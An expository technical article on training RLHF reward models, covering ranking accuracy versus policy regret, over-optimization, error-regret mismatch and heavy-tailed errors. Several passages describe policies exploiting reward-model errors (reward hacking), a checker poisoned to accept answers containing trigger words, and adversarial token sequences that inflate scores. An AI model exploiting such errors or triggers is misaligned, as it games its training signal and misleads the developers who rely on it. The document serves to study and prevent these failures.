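# Training reward models for the decisions they drive rather than for accuracy

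## How reward models are trained and then optimized

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use it as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for tasks, such as summarizing a post, where people can say which of two responses is better but nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over responses in which π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The quality that the designers want is the true reward, r*(x, y), which nobody can observe directly. The reward model's score, r(x, y), only approximates it, and the difference between the two is the reward error.

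RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one of several training stages in current practice, alongside imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Fitting the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to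 increase the reward model's scores for its responses to 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

To get from comparisons to scores, the pipeline relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their true rewards:

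P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% preference and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Write y_w for the response that the labeler preferred and y_l for the other. The loss on one comparison is then

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, this is a plain average over n comparisons, each with weight 1/n.

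Equally weighted pairs can still influence the parameters by different amounts. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the gap is about seven times as large. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have more influence. This influence depends only on the mismatch between score and label. The formula does not include the probability that a trained policy will produce the two responses, or how much harm a wrong score would do.

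In practice, the loss departs from a plain average over comparisons by giving each prompt equal weight. A ranking of four responses yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, and comparisons from the same ranking are closely correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's comparisons in one batch element and divided the loss by the number of comparisons. This weighting did not change how the loss relates to the policy.

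The loss also leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined, because adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the gaps between them. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt imply the same preferences and, under the usual training objective, the same optimal policy. A reward error therefore matters only relative to the errors on other responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 5 points too high, the optimal policy does not change. Developers set the constant by convention. In InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero.

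### Ranking accuracy and policy regret

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of labeled comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on preferences from the labelers who supplied their training data and 69.6% on preferences from other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to improve on this measure.

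A single accuracy figure can combine very different kinds of comparison. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. In 97.2% of comparisons, their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the same model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

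What the designers care about in the end is policy regret, the true performance lost by optimizing the reward model instead of the true reward. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses. Run the same optimizer twice, once on r* to get the policy π* and once on r to get π_r. The regret is

J(π*) − J(π_r).

If the optimizer also penalizes the policy for something else, such as distance from its starting point, J should include that penalty so that π* is the best policy by the measure in use and regret cannot be negative.

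Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different regret. Suppose a prompt has four responses with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the optimizer picks the one with the highest score. One reward model swaps the two worst responses, another swaps the two best, and neither makes any other mistake. Both order five of the six pairs correctly. With the first model, the optimizer still picks the best response, so the regret is 0. With the second, it picks the second-best response, so the regret is 1.

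### Two ways of optimizing a reward

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters do not change, but the returned responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own, and the difference grows with n.

Researchers measure that movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new distribution π, where π₀ is the reference policy from which optimization started. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0 for n = 1 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound.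 The bound can be loose, since the divergence is zero for every n if the reference policy always gives the same response.

The other optimizer is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The common algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the reference policy, with strength β. For each prompt the policy should then maximize

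(average of r(x, y) over y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

A smaller β means stronger optimization of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model saw in training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still had such a penalty in 2026, although developers have dropped it for many reasoning models trained on checkable answers.

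This objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns that average into KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_r.

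The optimizer multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. If one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.2. A constant added to every score cancels out. Real training only approximates this solution, because nobody can sum over all possible texts and PPO works from samples. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so they could train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

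### The gold-model experiment

Optimizing too strongly against an imperfect reward model can lead to over-optimization, in which the model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of policies against one of their reward models, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while human preference fell, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with what people preferred.

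Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and measured the gold score during optimization. Later work has copied this design many times, sometimes with a strong language model as the judge.

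The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the gold score of that policy set to zero, the curves fitted simple formulas:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss, and both take different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it at n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats by the customary formula.

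Larger reward models held up better under optimization. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit all sizes, and only b shrank as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model delayed the decline. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

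They attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. If a proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would yield less true reward than the scores predicted, but the expected true reward would still rise, so such noise cannot explain the fall.

One example from the experiment used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a remark about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. A gold model is a learned model with errors of its own, and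 its proxies may share some of them. The experiment measures the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### The question of weighting

The loss and the optimizer thus deal with different sets of responses. The loss averages over the pairs that labelers saw. In InstructGPT, most of those pairs came from the supervised policies, and only some were on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy being trained. The optimizer raises the probability of any response that scores highly, including kinds with little labelled data.

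If we had unlimited comparisons of every possible response and a reward model flexible enough to reproduce r*, the weights in the loss would not matter, since any positive weights would lead to the same answer. But real comparisons are limited, and real reward models may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. Fitting then means accepting some errors to avoid others, and the weights determine which errors are accepted. The Bradley-Terry average sets these weights without reference to the policy. Decision-focused learning instead trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions, which suggests that the loss for a reward model could take into account what the optimizer will do with its scores.

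## How a scoring error becomes a worse policy

The same scoring error can ruin one policy and barely change another. The closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective shows why, because it converts any set of scores directly into a policy. A prompt with four possible responses illustrates the main effects.

### Four responses and three reward models

Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its average true reward is 1. As in the earlier example, Model 1 swaps the scores of the two worst responses and Model 2 swaps those of the two best. Model 3 swaps the scores of A and C, which reverses the order of the three lower responses but leaves D on top. Each model's optimized policy is found by multiplying each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

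| Scores used | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Average true reward, β = 1 | Average true reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 6 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 1.21 | 2.79 |

Under light optimization (β = 1), Model 3 does badly because response A starts four times as likely as D and scores only one point less, so it keeps 49% of the probability. Under stronger optimization (β = 0.25), a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 55, so D gets 93% of the probability and A falls to 7%. Model 2 puts 99% of the probability on C, the second-best response, and optimizing harder only brings its average closer to 2. Although Model 3 orders half the pairs wrongly, it overtakes Model 2 once β falls below about 0.46.

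Measuring the size of the errors instead of whether pairs are ordered correctly does not help here. The mean squared error, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, is 0.7 for Model 1, 0.3 for Model 2 and 2.4 for Model 3. Model 2 has the lowest error but produces the worst policy of the three at β = 0.25.

### The regret identity

A general formula covers every such case. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write δ(y) = r*(y) − r(y) for the reward error, which is positive when the reward model underrates a response. Let the performance of a policy include the KL penalty:

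J(π) = (average of r* under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best policy by this measure is π_r*, which has log π_r*(y) = log π₀(y) + r*(y)/β − log Z*, where Z* is the normalizing sum for the true reward. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π ‖ π_r*) gives

β · KL(π ‖ π_r*) = β log Z* − J(π).

Setting π = π_r* makes the left side zero, so J(π_r*) = β log Z*. The policy regret of any policy is therefore β times its KL divergence from the best one. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives a similar proof. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends the result to sequences of decisions, such as writing a text token by token. The regret is then β times the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the policy itself reaches.

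The next step brings in the reward model. The two optimal policies differ only through the error, since π_r*(y) is proportional to π_r(y) · exp(δ(y)/β). Writing E for an average over responses drawn from π_r, this gives

regret = β · KL(π_r ‖ π_r*) = β · log E[exp((δ − E[δ])/β)].

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists both forms of the identity among the elementary properties of KL-penalized regret. A constant error again causes no regret, because δ − E[δ] is then zero for every response.

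When the errors are small compared with β, the exponential is close to 1 + z + z²/2, with z = (δ − E[δ])/β. The average of z is zero, which leaves

regret ≈ Var(δ) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses drawn from the optimized policy. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) contains a calculation that explains why the first-order term vanishes. The regret is a difference between two log-normalizers, each multiplied by β, minus the average error. Raising one response's score slightly changes β log Z by the size of the change times the probability of that response under the policy, and the average error changes by the same amount.

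This approximation is the natural candidate for a decision loss for reward models. It can also be written for pairs. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent samples from the optimized policy, the variance of δ is half the average of (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))², so

regret ≈ E[(δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))²] / (4β).

The quantity in brackets is the reward model's error in estimating the reward gap between two responses. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula depends on gaps between paired responses, but its pairs come from the policy that training will produce. That policy depends on the reward model, so the right weight for each pair changes whenever the reward model does.

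For errors as large as those in the four-response example, the approximation becomes unreliable as β shrinks:

| | Exact regret, β = 1 | Var(δ)/(2β), β = 1 | Exact regret, β = 0.25 | Var(δ)/(2β), β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Model 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Model 3 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Model 2 shows the more serious failure. Its optimized policy produces C 99% of the time, so the variance of the reward error across the policy's responses is tiny. The loss comes from D, which the reward model underrates and the policy almost never produces. The exact formula accounts for this loss because exp(δ/β) gives a large weight to underrated responses, even rare ones. Someone who checked the reward model only on samples from this policy would see very few examples of this error.

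An exact version of the variance formula repairs this. Let π_t be proportional to π_r · exp(tδ/β), a path that leads from the policy produced by the reward model (t = 0) to the best policy (t = 1). Taylor's theorem then gives

regret = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_t(δ) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under π_t. For Model 2, this path passes through policies that split their probability between C and D, where the variance is close to 1. By the mean value theorem, the regret equals Var_t(δ)/(2β) for some policy on the path. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar argument with a reward function between the estimate and the truth, for the case in which the estimate never falls below the true reward. A reward model trained for its decisions therefore needs to be accurate on what the policy produces and also on what a better policy would produce.

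The first form of the identity holds for any policy, but the formulas in δ assume that the optimizer reaches the exact optimum. They leave out errors that slow training or make it stall.

### The weight on high-scoring responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a special case in which the effect of an error depends on where in the quality range it falls. The paper assumes that the score is a function of the true reward alone, r = f(r*). It measures true reward on a scale that makes it uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of what that policy produces. On this scale, a policy's average true reward equals its win rate, the chance that its response beats a random one from the reference policy. The paper also assumes that the scores have the same uniform distribution, so a bad reward model assigns the same collection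 of scores as a perfect one, but to the wrong responses.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy depends only on β, whatever f is. For small β it is close to log(1/β) − 1 nats. The win rate is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the responses that score u. The formula is a weighted average of true reward, with a weight that grows exponentially with the score. At β = 1 the top tenth of scores carries 15% of the total weight. At β = 0.1 it carries 63%.

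Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed curves of win rate against KL divergence for several faulty reward models. One, "top c% wrong", reverses the order of the best c% of responses and scores the rest correctly. Another, "worst c% wrong", does the same to the worst c%. With c as a fraction, the formula implies that the first mistake does e^((1−c)/β) times as much harm as the second. For c = 0.1, the factor is about 2.5 at β = 1 and about 8,100 at β = 0.1.

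A reward model with much higher ranking accuracy can still produce a worse policy. At β = 0.03, where the policy has moved about 2.5 nats, a reward model that reverses the order of only the top 10% of responses ranks 99% of random pairs correctly and gives a win rate of about 0.92. One that reverses the bottom 90% ranks only 19% of pairs correctly but gives 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a perfect reward model. The published curves show the same pattern. Ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence, and ranking the top 40% correctly keeps it near the optimum throughout.

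Errors at the top of the ranking also reproduce the rise and fall of over-optimization. If the reward model reverses the order of the top half of responses, the win rate climbs from 0.50 to about 0.63 as β decreases to around 0.2. It then falls back towards 0.50 as β approaches zero, because the policy converges on the response the reward model now ranks first, which is actually the worst of the top half. If only the top tenth is reversed, the win rate falls slightly, from about 0.925 to 0.90.

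Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among the best responses, and that ranking those correctly is enough to guide training. This conclusion motivated their work on written grading rubrics, but it depends heavily on their assumptions. If the score is a function of true reward, two equally bad responses must receive the same score, which rules out a reward model that scores most bad answers correctly but overrates flattering ones. If the scores must keep the same distribution, the model cannot overrate some responses without underrating others, and no response can receive a score outside the normal range. Measuring quality as a percentile also means that a dangerous answer counts as no worse than any other answer ranked last.

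The theorem also differs from its usual summary in that the exponential weight attaches to responses with high *scores*, whatever their true quality. In the "top c% wrong" curves, the high-scoring responses are still good ones, because the errors only mix up good responses with each other. But a bad response can also score near the top, as A does under Model 3. Accuracy among the best responses is therefore enough only if the reward model also keeps bad responses from scoring that high.

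### Error-regret mismatch

Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in a reward model's training data. The regret identity involves a different distribution, that of the optimized policy. If D is the reference policy's distribution, the mean squared error can grow by as much as the largest ratio π_r(y)/π₀(y) when one moves to the optimized policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves that this ratio is at most

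exp((highest score − average score under π₀) / β).

If the highest score is 3 points above the average and β is 0.25, the bound is about 160,000. The ratio also cannot exceed 1/π₀(y), so the largest increases can occur only for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The training data contain few of these responses.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied when a low test error guarantees low regret. They use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error on the data distribution D but whose optimal policy has high regret. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards under D, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call D safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with error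 at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

The positive result is that any D that gives every response to every prompt some probability is safe once ε is small enough. The required ε, however, is proportional to the smallest probability that D gives to any response. With a single prompt, the sufficient condition reduces to

ε < L · (smallest probability under D) / √2,

and Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to a factor of √2. With a million equally likely responses and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. A language model has vastly more possible responses than that.

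The negative result starts from a fixed ε. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the responses it uses have a total probability below ε under D. A reward model can rate those responses above all others and be correct everywhere else. Its average error stays small because the data almost never include those responses, but the bad policy is now optimal. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no responses, every D is unsafe, because its probabilities add up to one and cannot cover all of those policies well. For example, if ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough.

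In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong summarizing the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. The reward model learns to penalize harmful answers, but these can take many forms, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. That form is so rare in the training data that mistakenly giving it a high score hardly changes the model's average error.

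Regularization, a penalty for leaving the reference policy, weakens these results without removing them. The positive result then guarantees only that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy when ε is small enough. The negative result applies only if the probability that D gives to a worst-case policy's responses is below ε/(1 + C) instead of ε, where C is a finite constant that depends on the strength of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a separate version for RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons sampled from the reference policy. In that version, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response to which the reference policy gives a low enough probability.

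The closed-form solution shows why the KL penalty gives so little protection here. For a response with reference probability p to become as likely as all the others combined, its score must exceed theirs by about β · log(1/p), so the required lead grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer. With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-billion response needs a lead of about 2.1 points. If its correct score is typical, a scoring error of that size would create the lead while adding only about two billionths of a point to the reward model's average error under the reference policy.

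These are worst-case results, as Fluri points out in the summary. A single adversarially chosen reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often generalize much better than worst-case theory suggests, so the results do not show how often error-regret mismatch happens in practice, only that a low average error cannot rule it out. For the case without regularization, Fluri and colleagues also derived an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward, which restricts the test to toy problems.

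### Heavy-tailed errors

The previous results concern where errors fall, but their size also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that very large errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error (the opposite sign to δ), and ask how often the reference policy produces extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as in a power law. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

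Their first theorem starts from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof moves a small amount of probability, c/t, to scores above a threshold t. This adds about c or more to the average, since the moved probability lands on values of at least t. The KL cost is roughly

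(c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Moving a probability of 0.001 to scores above 10,000 raises the average by at least about 10 points and adds about 0.02 nats of KL divergence from the original distribution. If the chance were e^(−t), the same move would add about 10 nats. In the first, heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves exactly like the reference policy in 99.9% of its responses and gets an enormous reward from the rest. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument from distributions of scores to the policies of language models. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy gets almost no more true reward than the reference policy does. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation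 that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize it.

The formulas in the earlier sections also fail when the score is heavy-tailed. The closed-form policy requires the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy to be finite, but that average is now infinite for every β. The penalized objective then has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues note that the low-KL policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true reward could still rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because they expect the policy to trade quality for more extreme scoring errors.

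If X and V are instead independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when they modeled optimization as keeping only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, but grows indefinitely if the error's tail is sufficiently light.

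To find out which case applies to real reward models, they tested two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked approximately normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

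If these errors are light-tailed, their tails alone cannot explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of true quality, and that responses with large positive errors tend to have low true quality. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the reward model is exactly right except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4, so the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Very high scores still come almost entirely from this noisy middle range, so the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold stays bounded however high the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but the shape of the normal tail implies that it is 1.

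Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and worked through two cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When only responses that score above m remain, the average true reward is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that the factor is positive and the true reward keeps growing as the threshold rises. They call this outcome benign because the true reward grows even though its correlation with the score fades to zero among the selected responses. Without this assumption, the factor can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and every increase in the threshold lowers the true reward. A large error that tends to favour bad responses can therefore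 make optimization harmful even without a heavy tail.

How an error relates to the true reward can matter as much as how large the error gets. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest, so optimization drives the true reward to its minimum. Among errors of this kind, *lighter* tails make the true reward fall faster, because an error of a given size then occurs only at a lower true reward.

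One response to heavy tails is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · log(average over π of (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1)).

This penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a few rare responses far more likely. For a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, a fixed limit on it provably limits how far the average score can rise. A similar limit can be derived for best-of-n, where the score can grow only as a power of log n. Both results limit how much the score can be inflated, but they don't guarantee that the true reward improves.

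Zhang, Li and colleagues also changed a reward model's scores without changing its ranking accuracy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of all scores, so ranking accuracy stays the same and best-of-n would choose the same responses. When the tails were heavy, the policy's gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They created these heavy tails artificially and do not claim that ordinary reward models have them. In a second experiment, they let a policy attack a reward model directly with raw token sequences, including ones that decode to nonsense. Heavier tails then appeared under the KL penalty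 without any transformation of the scores, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then declined.

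## Harmful, harmless and helpful errors in policy-gradient training

The formulas so far describe the policy at the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, but training usually stops well before that point. Razin, Wang and colleagues note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that developers commonly make only a few passes over the prompts, to avoid over-optimization. In such short runs, a reward error matters because it affects the path the policy takes and how fast it changes, as well as the optimum it moves toward.

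### Probability times advantage

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. The simplest case has one prompt and gives each response y its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, with π(y) proportional to e^θ(y). Let V be the policy's current average score. A small increase in θ(y) raises the probability of y and lowers all the others in proportion, so V changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − V). With very small training steps, this gives

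dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y), where A(y) = r(y) − V.

A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which response y's score exceeds the policy's current average. A response with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.1 gets five times the push of a response with probability 0.01 and an advantage of 1.

With a KL penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces r(y). The policy then stops changing when every advantage is zero, which happens exactly at the closed-form optimum. The equation also shows how long the probability of a rare response may take to reach its optimal value.

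A positive advantage does not guarantee that a response becomes more likely, since probabilities must add up to one. The growth rate of π(y) is

π(y)A(y) − (sum over all responses z of π(z)² A(z)),

so a good response can lose probability while a more common one is growing faster.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic answer checkers, describes a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues that supports the product rule. They made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained a trigger. The damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

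### Harmless errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the product rule to sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. The analysis covers a single prompt, with exact gradients and no KL penalty.

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's initial average. The response's advantage is then negative and stays negative, because the policy's average, V, never falls during this kind of training. Whether the score is slightly or far too low makes little difference. In the four-response example from the previous section, Model 1 swaps the scores of the two worst responses, but both scores, 1 and 0, are below the reference policy's average of 1.1, so training makes both responses less likely. The exception is an error that puts the best response below the average, because the policy then moves away from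 it.

Errors on improbable responses are also harmless for a while. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a set of responses that the initial policy rarely produces. Shang and colleagues prove that if the set's initial probability is small enough, training on the reward model's scores gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward up to a time T, where one unit of time is ten gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The required probability shrinks exponentially with T. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the policies may differ by at most 0.01 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ is enough for T = 1, but T = 2 requires about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

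This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' finding that a rare, overrated response can ruin the optimal policy. With separate logits, a one-in-a-billion response with an advantage of 2 initially gains only two billionths of a logit per unit of time, so a short run ends long before the policy favors that response. Language models are less protected than this suggests, because their responses share parameters. In the general equation, each response z also moves the logit of y by π(z)A(z) times the similarity of their internal features. Training on common responses can therefore make a similar rare one more likely.

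Errors unrelated to a response's content mostly affect the speed of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that gives a score of 1 to a fraction a of correct responses and a fraction b of wrong ones. The difference in average advantage between correct and wrong responses is proportional to a − b. In the paper's model, accuracy eventually becomes perfect if a > b, with noise only slowing the process, and learning reverses if a < b. In experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, learning also changed direction at a = b.

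Reward errors can do more damage in real training than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that one 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. A 7-billion-parameter model from another family still reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% flipped, compared with 76% without noise.

### Mediocre responses and stalling

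Surprisingly, some reward errors are helpful. If a mediocre response starts out more likely than the best one, scoring it too low can make the true reward rise faster.

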